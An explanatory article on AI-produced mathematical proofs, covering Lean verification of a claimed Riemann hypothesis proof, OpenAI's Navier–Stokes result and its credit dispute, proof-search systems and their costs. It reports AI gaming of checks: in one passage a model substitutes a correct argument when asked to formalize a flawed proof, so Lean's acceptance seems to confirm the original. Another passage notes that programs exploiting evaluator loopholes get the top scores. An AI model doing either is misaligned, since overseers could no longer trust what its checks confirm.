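Alpöge and Claude worked on the proof from 6 October to 16 November. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Alpöge's account that he chose the direction and Claude far outpaced him near the end. They started from Stepanov's proof of an analogous statement in which polynomials replace whole numbers. His argument uses multiplicity, the number of times a function vanishes at the same point. Multiplicity involves derivatives, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

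Alpöge steered the work towards combining two ideas that had succeeded in a simplified setting. Those ideas led him and Claude to try imitating multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one automorphic form (a highly symmetric function) into another. For a sum over the primes and their powers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X. Alpöge says this suggestion would astonish other mathematicians the most. According to CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu*, he says he knows little about automorphic forms, which the proof relies on.

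He published a four-page note and a Lean library of about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* estimates that the library is larger than all the Lean code people had ever written. According to International Business Times, the figure of 250,000 pages in some reports was a joke, for which Alpöge has apologised.

A day later, the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems, certified both the statement and the proof of the hypothesis. On 12 November, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had by chance published a list of questions to ask about any "Lean-verified" proof. Xataka summarises the questions as whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean.

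The statement was sound because Alpöge used the definition already in Mathlib instead of writing his own. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year earlier, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. In words, if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither a negative even integer nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, while a function in Lean must have a value everywhere.

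TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho* reports that dozens of people compiled the library without errors and obtained the same proof file. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) kept a public log of his own checks. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that a rebuild on a machine without a network connection reproduced the 61.5-billion-byte file exactly. According to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), the library's five main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms and matched the intended statements in checks with two independent comparison tools.

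To rule out a flaw in Lean, the people checking the proof used several programs besides the official kernel. They ran these programs on an export of the proof that contains no executable code, so nothing hidden in the source files could interfere. Mint (2026) quotes the joint statement, which names two of the programs, con-leche and con-ron, for which there are formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives running times from Sutherland's log of about 3 minutes for con-leche and 28 minutes for nanoda, a checker developed separately from Lean. A fourth program, lean4lean, at first hit a limit on computing steps in five of the 175,187 files, but accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit.

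On 22 November the official kernel was still checking the full export, although it had already accepted every file separately. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the main checks and found no errors. IlSoftware.it's *Una delle prove matematiche più importanti di sempre passa il controllo* reports that nanoda accepted 1,484,729 definitions and theorems in his run. The proof could be wrong only if bugs in all these programs let the same error through, or if number theorists had overlooked a fault in the one-line definition. Both seem very unlikely.

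Alpöge also claims the generalized Riemann hypothesis, but the joint certificate covers only the classical one. The generalized hypothesis concerns Dirichlet L-functions, which resemble the zeta function except that each term has a coefficient from a repeating pattern. One of them is 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + ..., which helps to compare the primes that leave remainder 1 on division by 4 with those that leave remainder 3. The five theorems that Sutherland checked include generalized ones, and *Гипотеза Римана* reports that they cover all Dirichlet L-functions but no wider class. So the software has accepted a proof of the generalized hypothesis as stated in Alpöge's library, but the two organisations have not vouched for that statement of it. For the broader extended Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge says only that he expects the method to work.

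Checking a similarly ambitious proof written by a human is much slower. Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a draft of over 900 pages on the same hypothesis without AI. He showed it to other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement, and Understanding AI reports that they are still working through it. The comparison is not entirely fair, since Masullo says the draft has problems and is far from ready, but even a finished manuscript of that length would take referees a long time to check.

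The Clay Institute has not yet decided whether to award its prize for the Riemann hypothesis. According to Techno-Science (2026), the conditions include publication in an eligible outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. NTV's *Levent Alpöge 1 milyon dolarlık ödülü alabilecek mi?* (2026) reports that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC in early December that discussions were continuing and that the rules predated AI. No journal had yet published a version that people can read, so the two-year wait had not begun. Whether anyone understands the proof is a separate matter from whether it is correct.

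### When the paper and the code differ

Unlike Alpöge, OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof in two forms, a written proof and a formalization in Lean, both announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) showed in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean check does not confirm the written proof, because the two contain different arguments.

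In a school-level example, researchers gave ChatGPT a flawed proof that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The claim is true, but the proof used the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while p(0) is 1. The researchers asked for this argument in Lean code that compiles, and the model returned a valid proof that used the correct factorization, (x + 1)(x − 1)². Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted the "translation" would conclude that the original argument was sound.

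This happens because people usually have the model revise its code until Lean accepts it as a proof of the theorem, and nothing in this loop compares the code with the prose. If a step in the prose is wrong, the model can succeed only by finding a different step.

Bastounis and colleagues closely examined two passages of the Navier–Stokes paper. One is a lemma that bounds the solution of an auxiliary equation in terms of its input. To control the first m derivatives of the solution, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean theorem uses m + 5. Both arguments break the input into waves and add up a series over their frequencies. The terms shrink as the inverse third power of the frequency in the paper and as the inverse fourth in the code, and this faster decay requires one more derivative of the input. The Lean bound is therefore weaker, and its proof does not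 verify the paper's bound.

The other passage comes from a proof that two solutions of the equations must be the same. The paper bounds a term involving the pressure by a single measure of how much the two velocities differ. The Lean bound also depends on how sharply that difference varies in space, and neither bound simply replaces the other. The paper cites a published theorem about Riesz transforms, operations that help recover the pressure from the velocity. The Lean proof instead uses a special case of this theorem that is much easier to prove.

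Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. Lean accepts the final theorem, so the bounds used in the code must be strong enough to prove it. But because of the mismatch, the Lean check does not guarantee the paper's own lemmas, which matters to a mathematician who wants to reuse one of them. OpenAI describes the repository's contents as formalizations of "the results presented in" the paper. That can be accurate even if the proofs differ, but readers can easily take it to mean that the paper's own proofs were formalized.

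Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. This is plausible, but the prose proof would still need its own check. Buzzard said at a Royal Society meeting in October that AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

The study also contains a theoretical result that resolving ambiguities in mathematical prose is in general harder than the halting problem. The halting problem is to decide whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop, and no algorithm can solve it for all programs. But the result concerns the worst case among all possible texts, so it gives little reason to think that an ordinary lemma is hard to translate. Human referees face the same ambiguities and usually resolve them.

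Language models may help find mismatches. When Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT about the two passages, it identified the discrepancies in 3 minutes 24 seconds and 3 minutes 8 seconds. They had pointed it to the right passage and told it they were concerned about the translation, which makes the task easier than searching a whole paper. They don't report how often the model finds fault with a faithful translation. Still, a person can check a specific complaint by comparing the passage with its translation, so a false alarm only wastes time.

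Another solution is to have people check the prose and Lean check the code. For a result about the zeta function in August 2026, Anthropic had Alpöge and Ralph Furman study Claude's argument while Claude and another employee formalized the result. The code passed Comparator. This works if the argument is short enough for two people to study.

### What Mathlib lacks

An ordinary paper can cite a standard theorem without proving it. A Lean proof can use that theorem only if it is already in Lean's library, Mathlib, or if someone proves it first. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that recreating missing results may take more work than the new argument itself, so they expect scores on their benchmark to understate mathematical ability, possibly by a lot. The benchmark also leaves out some questions because even stating them would take long definitions that Mathlib does not contain.

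Partial differential equations, which include the Navier–Stokes equations, are one area with gaps. In September 2026, *Formalization of the Galerkin Construction for the Two-Dimensional Navier–Stokes Equations in Lean* presented, as new work, a formal version of a standard construction for flows in the plane. It cites separate Lean projects on elliptic equations, the damping of waves in plasmas and weak solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations. Such scattered results are harder to use than results in one library, because code written for one version of Lean often needs repairs to run on another. The Galerkin project uses version 4.30, while *The Positive Defect Problem*, from the same month, uses 4.33. The Lean FRO has listed partial differential equations as a topic for Tau Ceti, along with universal covers (a tool from topology) and reductive algebraic groups (important in number theory).

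A theorem missing from the library can also change the proof, because a model may need less effort to work around the theorem than to formalize it. This could be why OpenAI's Lean code avoids the published theorem on Riesz transforms, although Bastounis and colleagues do not say so. In that case, the missing theorem would have caused part of the mismatch with the paper.

With enough computing power, a system can write the missing theory itself. Alpöge's library depends directly only on Mathlib, so it has to contain everything else the argument needs, and a good part of its 17 million lines may be background theory that a human author would have cited. A model run on a budget of $300 per problem can write very little of this theory, and may fail on a problem even when it has the right idea.

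## Searching for a proof, and what the search costs

A reliable checker makes it worthwhile to run a model that nearly always fails. Suppose each attempt independently has a 1% chance of producing a valid proof. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. With 300 attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to 95%. Lean checks the attempts and identifies the valid proof, so nobody has to read the failed ones.

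Without a checker, nobody knows which of the 100 attempts is valid. Someone who picks one at random gets a valid proof 1% of the time, no better than making a single attempt. An unreliable checker improves the odds, but only to a limit. If it accepts every valid proof and 1% of the invalid ones, then on average about one valid proof and one invalid proof will pass out of 100 attempts. A proof that passes is therefore valid about half the time, and making more attempts does not change that.

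According to Aarhus University, AI for research mathematics is developing along two lines, with some systems writing Lean for a compiler to check and others writing prose for experts to check. Thousands of failed attempts are practical only for the systems that write Lean, because every attempt in prose takes up an expert's time.

At $1 per attempt and a 1% success rate, a proof of this theorem costs $100 on average. But nobody knows the success rate on an unsolved problem in advance, and a hundred failures don't show whether the rate is 1% or the model cannot solve the problem. Independent attempts are also wasteful, because each one starts from nothing even if the last one nearly succeeded. Developers have therefore built systems that use what earlier attempts produced.

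### Evolving programs

Google DeepMind's FunSearch combines a language model with an evolutionary search and an automatic evaluator, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) puts it. AlphaEvolve applies the same idea to larger programs. Both search for a program that constructs a mathematical object, instead of searching for the object directly. A search for large Sidon sets among the numbers from 1 to N could go like this:

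1. A person writes the evaluator. It runs a candidate program, checks that the output is a Sidon set and returns the number of elements as the score.
2. The person also supplies a simple program to start from. It goes up from 1 and takes every number that creates no repeated difference. For N = 7 it takes 1, 2 and 4, has to reject 5, 6 and 7, and scores 3.
3. The system shows the language model some of the best programs so far and asks for a better one. The model might write a program that takes N first and then goes up from 1.
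4. The evaluator runs the new program. For N = 7 it takes 7, 1, 2 and 5 and scores 4, which is the maximum.
5. The new program joins the pool, and the system returns to step 3.

A real evaluator would test many values of N, so a program couldn't score well just by printing 1, 2, 5, 7. If a loophole remains, the programs that exploit it get the highest scores, and the system then builds on them.

The method works well when the score rises gradually, since a set of 11 elements is progress towards a set of 12. Searching for programs also helps because a few lines of code can describe an enormous set, and a mathematician can read them to see how the construction works. But the method needs a problem with a generator–verifier gap, where the answer is an object that a computer can check. Adamczewski (2026) points out in *OEIS Open* that the vast majority of open problems instead ask for a proof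 of a general statement.

### Searching through Lean proofs

AlphaProof searches for such proofs directly. People usually write Lean proofs with tactics, short commands that each change what remains to be proved. AlphaProof treats the remaining goals as a position in a game and each tactic as a move. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that AlphaProof adapts the tree search of AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier program for chess and Go.

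A system searching for a proof that n² + n is even for every natural number n uses a neural network to suggest several tactics and estimate how promising the resulting positions are. One tactic splits the claim into cases for even and odd n. Lean carries it out and returns a smaller goal for each case. If n = 2m, then n² + n is 2(2m² + m), and if n = 2m + 1, it is 2(2m + 1)(m + 1), so a few more tactics finish each case. When a tactic doesn't lead to a proof, the search returns to an earlier position and tries another.

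The network is essential because the number of possible tactic sequences grows quickly with their length. With ten plausible tactics at every position, there are 10²⁰ sequences of 20 tactics. If the network narrowed the choice to two at each position, there would be about a million.

At each position, the search needs only one tactic that works, but if a tactic leaves several goals, the search must prove all of them. AlphaProof starts with the goal that looks hardest. This makes sense because any work on the easier goals is wasted if the hardest one is false or out of reach.

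The network first learned to imitate human proofs from libraries such as Mathlib. Its developers then automatically translated large numbers of problems into Lean, which gave it much more to practise on. On a hard problem, AlphaProof continues its reinforcement learning during the search, so the network adapts to that problem.

Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, introduced AlphaProof Nexus, which applies evolution to unfinished proofs. Its pool contains proof sketches, Lean files that compile but may still have `sorry` in place of some steps. This sketch sets out the plan for n² + n and leaves both cases open:

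```
theorem even_sq_add (n : ℕ) : Even (n^2 + n) := by
  rcases Nat.even_or_odd n with h | h
  · sorry
  · sorry
```

As Adamczewski describes the system, agents running Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each take a sketch from the pool and revise it over several rounds, using Lean's error messages. An agent can pass any open goal to AlphaProof. A shared store keeps AlphaProof's results, so other agents don't have to repeat the search.

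To decide which sketches deserve more work, the system uses a smaller model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, to rank them by how plausible, clear and novel they are. Counting the gaps in each sketch would not be enough, because a single gap may contain the whole difficulty of the proof. The system converts the rankings into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess, and usually continues from highly rated sketches, but it sometimes tries neglected ones. A bad ranking wastes money but cannot produce a false theorem, because the search ends only when a sketch has no gaps left and passes the final check.

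Tsoukalas and colleagues report that AlphaProof Nexus solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems at a few hundred dollars per problem. If each of the 344 failures cost as much as a success, the cost per solved problem, including failures, was about 39 times that amount, or nearly $12,000 at $300 per attempt.

Mathematicians who worked with the system said that even failed attempts helped them understand a problem better, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*. Because Lean had already checked the rest of a sketch, they could concentrate on the goals still open.

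### A plain agent with a few tools

In August 2026 Tom Adamczewski of the research institute Epoch AI tested how well general language models do without this machinery. His agent is a simple loop with a command line, a text editor and a tool that reports the remaining time and budget. Its sandbox contains Lean with Mathlib, Python and the computer algebra system SageMath, but has no network connection.

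The model decides when to calculate examples, look for a counterexample or write Lean. The loop ends when the agent proves or disproves the conjecture, uses up its budget or has worked for 72 hours. The model keeps nothing from a failed approach except what it learned from it during the run.

Tsoukalas and colleagues drew the test from 2,649 open conjectures in the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public catalogue to which anyone can submit sequences of whole numbers. They had Gemini select 500 that were interesting and suitable for automated proof but not famous, and then translate them into Lean. Eight dropped out for technical reasons, leaving 492.

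One of them concerns the remainders when 1², 2², ..., n² are divided by n. For n = 5 they are 1, 4, 4, 1 and 0, which add up to 10. Aspen Meissner conjectured in 2025 that this sum is never more than (n² − 1)/2, rounded down, which is 12 for n = 5. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 proved it for $86. The question is elementary, but the proof uses Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function described above.

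Another comes from Zhi-Wei Sun, who added the number of primes up to k(k + 1) to the number of primes up to m(m + 1)/2, for positive whole numbers k and m. He conjectured in 2015 that only 1, 4 and 6 can be written as such a sum in exactly one way. An agent disproved this for $41 by showing that 51,156 also has only one such expression, with k = 16 and m = 1,119, which give 58 and 51,098 primes.

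### How many conjectures the agents resolved

With one attempt per conjecture and a limit of $50 each, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of the 492 conjectures, or 30%. GPT-5.5 resolved 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. AlphaProof Nexus had resolved 44 of the same conjectures, or 9%. When Adamczewski rechecked Claude's proofs with Comparator, Claude's score fell to 144, mainly because five of the formal statements had an unusual defect.

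The successful runs cost an average of $6 with GPT-5.5, $9 with Gemini and $10 with Claude. AlphaProof Nexus's developers estimated their average at roughly $10. These figures leave out the failures. If each of Claude's 345 failed runs used its full $50, Claude's whole test cost about $18,700, or $127 per resolved conjecture.

The gap between 30% and 9% is large, but the systems used different models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 came out two to three months after the Gemini model in AlphaProof Nexus, and nobody has reported running that system's search with the newer models. The result shows that a current model can do well on these conjectures with a simple setup, but not how much of the difference comes from the simpler design.

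Adamczewski compared simple and elaborate designs with the same models, on a random subset of 100 conjectures and with a limit of $200 each. One version of the agent could delegate work to other agents, keep notes in permanent memory and maintain a task list. Another had access to 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. Neither did better than the plain agent. With only 100 conjectures, the standard error on a score is about five percentage points, so the test could have missed a small improvement. The papers might help more on well-studied problems. For 47% of the 492 conjectures, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no links or references.

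Spending more money helped. At $200 per conjecture, Claude Fable 5 resolved 44% of the subset, GPT-5.6 Sol 43%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash 29%, compared with Gemini's 22% on the full set at $50. Adamczewski found that the share of resolved conjectures rose by about ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending, with no clear sign of levelling off at $200. If that trend continued from 44%, reaching 54% would cost $2,000 per conjecture and reaching 64% would cost $20,000.

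The cost of repeated attempts may explain this pattern. If an attempt costs $1, a problem with a 10% success rate costs about $10 to solve, one with a 1% rate about $100, and one with a 0.1% rate about $1,000. If a tenth of the conjectures have each of these success rates, every tenfold increase in the budget makes another tenth affordable to solve.

The main limitation is that nobody knows how much these conjectures matter. Gemini had been told to leave out famous problems, and Adamczewski thinks most of the others have received little attention. Sun alone proposed 37% of them. Many may have stayed open because nobody had spent a week on them. Solving those would show that a model can do original work cheaply, but not that it can succeed where specialists have failed. On the 68 problems that Bloom chose for interest and difficulty, the best model resolved only 3%, even with a budget of $300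 per problem.

Some of the formal statements may also be wrong. People reviewed all 44 conjectures that AlphaProof Nexus resolved and found no mistranslations, but Adamczewski did not check the rest of the set. He expects it to contain some mistranslated conjectures and expects these to be easier to resolve, which would raise the scores. This matters less for comparing models, because a mistake that makes a conjecture easier should help all of them.

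In another respect, the scoring is too strict. An agent gets no credit for showing that a conjecture implies a famous open problem, although mathematicians would often accept that as a sufficient answer for now. Future models could also have an unfair advantage, because their training data may include the proofs that these agents found. The models in the test finished training before Tsoukalas and colleagues published their proofs.

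### The Navier–Stokes search

OpenAI's proof of September 2026 came from a much larger search. The Navier–Stokes equations treat a fluid as a continuous substance, and the open question was whether the speed of a flow that starts smoothly can grow without limit in a finite time. Viscosity, the fluid's internal friction, counteracts this growth by smoothing out the motion.

OpenAI claims that such a breakdown is possible in three dimensions. The fluid starts at rest and a smooth outside force acts on it. A vortex forms, spirals inwards and stretches into an ever thinner thread, spinning faster and faster while its total energy stays finite. An infinite force would trivially produce infinite speed, so the difficulty was to make the fluid's own motion cause the breakdown while the force stays smooth. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026)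 called the result, if it held up, by far the most important proof an AI model had yet found.

The company had been training a new model, significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, since 28 August. On 1 September it set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Institute offers a million dollars each, and on some easier problems. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages within their group. Some groups worked on statements A and B of the Navier–Stokes problem, in which flows always stay smooth, and others on C and D, in which flows can break down.

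The first success was on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to show that such a fluid can break down even without an outside force. OpenAI's researchers then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the big problems, moved agents to it from the others and gave them the Euler proof. They also used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with other groups.

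The group that found the proof had received such help and had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to formalize and verify the proof in Lean. The agents built on each other's work and people repeatedly redirected them, so their attempts were not independent, and the result can't be used to estimate a success rate for the next problem.

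### What it cost

The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens (words or parts of words) on Navier–Stokes, and 300 billion on all the problems together. OpenAI has not published an exact cost, but its executives told reporters that solving the problem cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The developer and blogger Simon Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million.

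That is only a rough estimate of what OpenAI spent, because the model had no public price, public prices usually include a profit, and the calculation leaves out the cost of the text that the agents read. The estimate is consistent with the executives' "millions".

For $6.5 million, Adamczewski and Bloom could have made more than 21,000 attempts at their limit of $300 each, enough to run a model on their whole set of 68 problems over 300 times. A model that fails within $300 may therefore still succeed with a budget a large company can afford. But nobody has reported how OpenAI's internal model does on Navier–Stokes with $300 or even $300,000, so we can't tell how much of the success came from the budget and how much from the better model.

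The $6.5 million also excludes most of the unsuccessful work. More than half of the tokens went to other problems, and the only other solution OpenAI announced at the time was for the Euler equations. A university department repeating the exercise would have to pay for the failures too, and would not know beforehand which problem would be solved.

### The dispute over its origin

OpenAI says it started the search after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "We were curious if ours could do it too."

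The company later realised that the rumour was about Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. As Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* explains, they had found a breakdown in the Euler equations with an outside force acting on the fluid, not a solution to Navier–Stokes.

Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on such problems for almost a year, using Claude and OpenAI's Codex, before a breakthrough on 15 August. They built on the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent several years constructing breakdowns with the help of rough outside forces. Buckmaster and Alpöge managed to use smooth ones. They verified their proof in Lean and wanted more time to make the written version readable, but published it on 7 September, the day before OpenAI's announcement.

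Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI turned to forcing, an often ignored part of the Navier–Stokes problem, only after learning of his work with Alpöge, Scientific American reports. The two had been putting their drafts into Codex. Buckmaster says he asked whether OpenAI's model had access to the drafts or had been trained on them. He says he was told that the model did not look up user data, but got no answer about training. He does not claim to know that OpenAI used the drafts. He also alleges that Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, pushed to remove Alpöge as an author because Alpöge works for a competitor.

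OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before its release. The company says it contacted them on 6 September because it believed they had solved Navier–Stokes too, and offered to publish at the same time, recognise their priority and show them all its prompts. OpenAI thinks it unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but cannot rule this out. Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, reports that Bubeck denied the allegations and said the agents had solved the Euler problem by totally different means.

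The public evidence doesn't show whether the drafts influenced OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Howlett writes that the proof uses a method similar to that of Buckmaster and Alpöge, and the timing is consistent with Buckmaster's suspicion. But the agents could also have found the method without the drafts. Statements C and D, which allow an outside force, are part of the official problem, and the agents' copy of the internet may well have included the papers by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. An outsider would need to see both the model's training data and the prompts to determine whether the drafts played a role.

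Even if they had no proof, the rumour was valuable. It gave others reason to think that current AI systems could solve problems of this kind, and so that an expensive search was more likely to succeed. Willison compares this with computer security, where a rumour of a flaw can now be enough for someone's agents to find it. He suggests that news of an unpublished proof could likewise lead others to spend millions trying to prove the result first.

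According to Understanding AI, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result on 20 November, claiming that a fluid can reach infinite speed without any outside force. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported shortly afterwards that nobody outside the team had checked the claim. The proof depends on a numerical certificate that the two had not yet released (Hindustan Times, *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*, 2026).

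## Known methods and new ideas

A correct solution to a problem listed as open may contain nothing new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. The solutions were correct, but GPT-5 had found them in papers that mathematicians had already published. Bloom, whose website listed the problems as open, objected that the post badly misrepresented what had happened. On his site, "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution. Weil deleted the post.

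Finding the papers was still useful. A mathematician who doesn't know that a problem is solved can waste months on it, and people who need the result can't use a solution they can't find. Keyword searches often miss old papers, because the author may have used different terms or mentioned the result only in passing. Igor Pak of UCLA told Quanta Magazine that ChatGPT is "fantastic in finding the right references", including connections that Google Scholar misses because it does not search by meaning. A mathematician can rule out a wrong suggestion with little effort by opening the paper, but a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that a problem is open.

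### From retrieval to new ideas

Tao (2026) points out in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that announcements of AI results often leave out how much of the solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom describe this as a range. At one end, the model reproduces a published solution. Further along, it applies or combines known results in a way nobody had tried, which can be legitimate research. Beyond that are solutions with a significant new idea.

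GPT-5's solutions of October 2025 belong at the first end, and they were easy to place because the model supplied the references. A proof that a model reproduces from its training data without a reference is harder to recognize, and such reproduction can also inflate benchmark scores. Even a famously difficult open problem may need only a small change to an existing method, and judging how small the change was requires someone who knows the existing methods well.

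GPT-6 Astra's solution to Erdős problem 74 shows why this takes time. The problem is about graphs, which are sets of points with some pairs joined by edges, and how many colours are needed to give joined points different colours. Suppose you can colour every n-point part of an infinite graph with two colours after deleting a few edges. Erdős, Hajnal and Szemerédi suspected that the whole graph might still need infinitely many colours, however slowly the permitted number of deletions grows with n. The model proved that three colours are enough if that number grows slowly enough.

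It did so in all six attempts, which cost $47 to $271 each. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think the six proofs contain three distinct arguments, but they say a proper opinion will take time. Comparing a proof with decades of literature takes much more work than comparing six proofs with each other.

The way models write makes it harder still. Tao complains that AI-written proofs often give too much space to trivial steps and too little to the most novel ones, and fail to relate the result to earlier work. In Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, the number theorist Melanie Matchett Wood notes that when a mathematician leaves out a closely related paper, colleagues assume that he or she didn't know about it. They can't assume this of a model, which has in some sense seen all of the earlier work.

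### The unit distance conjecture

The proof that Wood was discussing answers a question from 1946. If you place n points in the plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Points spaced one unit apart on a line give n − 1 pairs. A square grid gives about 2n, because most points have four neighbours at distance 1 and each pair is shared by two points.

Erdős did better by choosing a different unit. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², there are 16 ways to move a distance of √65 between points in the same grid, such as 8 across and 1 up. A large grid therefore has about 8n pairs at that distance, and shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes the distance 1. The number 65 works well because its prime factors, 5 and 13, both leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. Multiplying by another distinct prime of this kind doubles the number of moves.

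But the product of the primes cannot be much larger than n, or the distance won't fit inside the grid. The best grids therefore have about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C. Because log log n grows without limit, though extremely slowly, the exponent approaches 1.

Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better. Under the conjecture, for any fixed exponent above 1, such as 1.001, the number of pairs is less than n raised to that exponent once n is large enough. The best proven upper bound, from 1984, is a constant times n^(4/3). On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. For some fixed δ > 0, there are infinitely many n for which some arrangement has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs.

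The model's proof did not give a value for δ, but Will Sawin of Princeton University soon showed that δ can be 0.014. By a rough estimate, n^1.014 exceeds what Erdős's grids achieve only when n has around 10²¹ digits, so the result describes growth as n becomes very large.

To see how the construction works, treat the grid point (a, b) as the complex number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Among these numbers, called Gaussian integers, 5 is no longer prime, because 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing one factor by the other gives 3/5 + (4/5)i, which has length 1. Adding this number to any point leads to another point exactly one unit away, so it can serve as a step. Erdős's method stays within the Gaussian integers and uses more and more primes to get more steps. The model used a fixed set of primes and moved to larger and larger number systems. In the simplified version by Alon and colleagues,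 one prime is enough:

1. Start with a number field, a system that results from adding roots of a polynomial to the ordinary fractions. Adding i gives the numbers a + bi, where a and b are fractions. The degree of a field is how many fractions it takes to write down one element, which is 2 in this case. In certain fields of degree 2f, the prime 101 splits into f pairs of mirror-image factors, just as 5 splits into the single pair 2 + i and 2 − i.
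2. From each pair take k factors in total, which allows k + 1 choices of how many come from each side. Over all f pairs this makes (k + 1)^f combinations. They fall into h classes, and the ratio of two combinations in the same class corresponds to an element of the field. Dividing that element by its mirror image gives a step of length 1. The fullest class provides at least (k + 1)^f/h different steps.
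3. Each element can be placed in the plane in f essentially different ways. Collect the elements with a certain fixed denominator for which all f positions lie within a fixed distance of a centre. A step has length 1 in every position, so a step from an element well inside the collection leads to another element of it. Then plot just one position for each element.
4. Count the points and the pairs. For suitable constants A and B there are at most A^f points and at least B^f pairs one unit apart. If A were 10 and B were 11, then n points would have about n^1.04 pairs, however large f became.

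The proof needs B to be larger than A. A large enough k achieves this, as long as neither h nor the typical spacing between elements grows too fast with f. A theorem of Golod and Shafarevich gives an infinite sequence of fields in which both grow slowly enough and 101 splits as required. With the numbers that Alon and colleagues chose, the exponent exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. According to *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026), the larger exponent comes from fields with many small primes.

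Most of these tools were known. Alon and colleagues trace the counting in step 2 to an idea of Ellenberg and Venkatesh, and note that Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had constructed such sequences of fields with infinitely many splitting primes. Others had used similar sequences to build error-correcting codes and to pack spheres in many dimensions. The new step was letting the degree grow without limit for a question about the plane.

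Sawin explains why that step was hard to see. The obvious way to generalise the grid is to fix one number field and take larger and larger sets of its elements. Every choice of field gives Erdős's old bound again, so nothing suggests that a bigger field would help. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, had briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. He thought of letting the degree grow, but found the prospect "very scary" because such attempts take a long time and often fail.

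Belief in the conjecture was another obstacle. Bloom thinks people probably spent most of their effort trying to prove it, since Erdős always said it was true. The number theorist Arul Shankar read the model's working and found that the model spent most of it looking for a counterexample. Wood believes that the experts who wrote the joint paper would have found a counterexample themselves if somebody had brought them together a month earlier to look for one, but nobody had a reason to do so.

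### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map uses polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. For example, the map that turns (x, y) into (x + y², y) can easily be reversed by subtracting the square of the second number from the first. The Jacobian determinant is calculated from the derivatives of the polynomials. If it isn't zero at a point, the map is reversible near that point, so nearby inputs have different outputs. In this example, the determinant is 1 everywhere.

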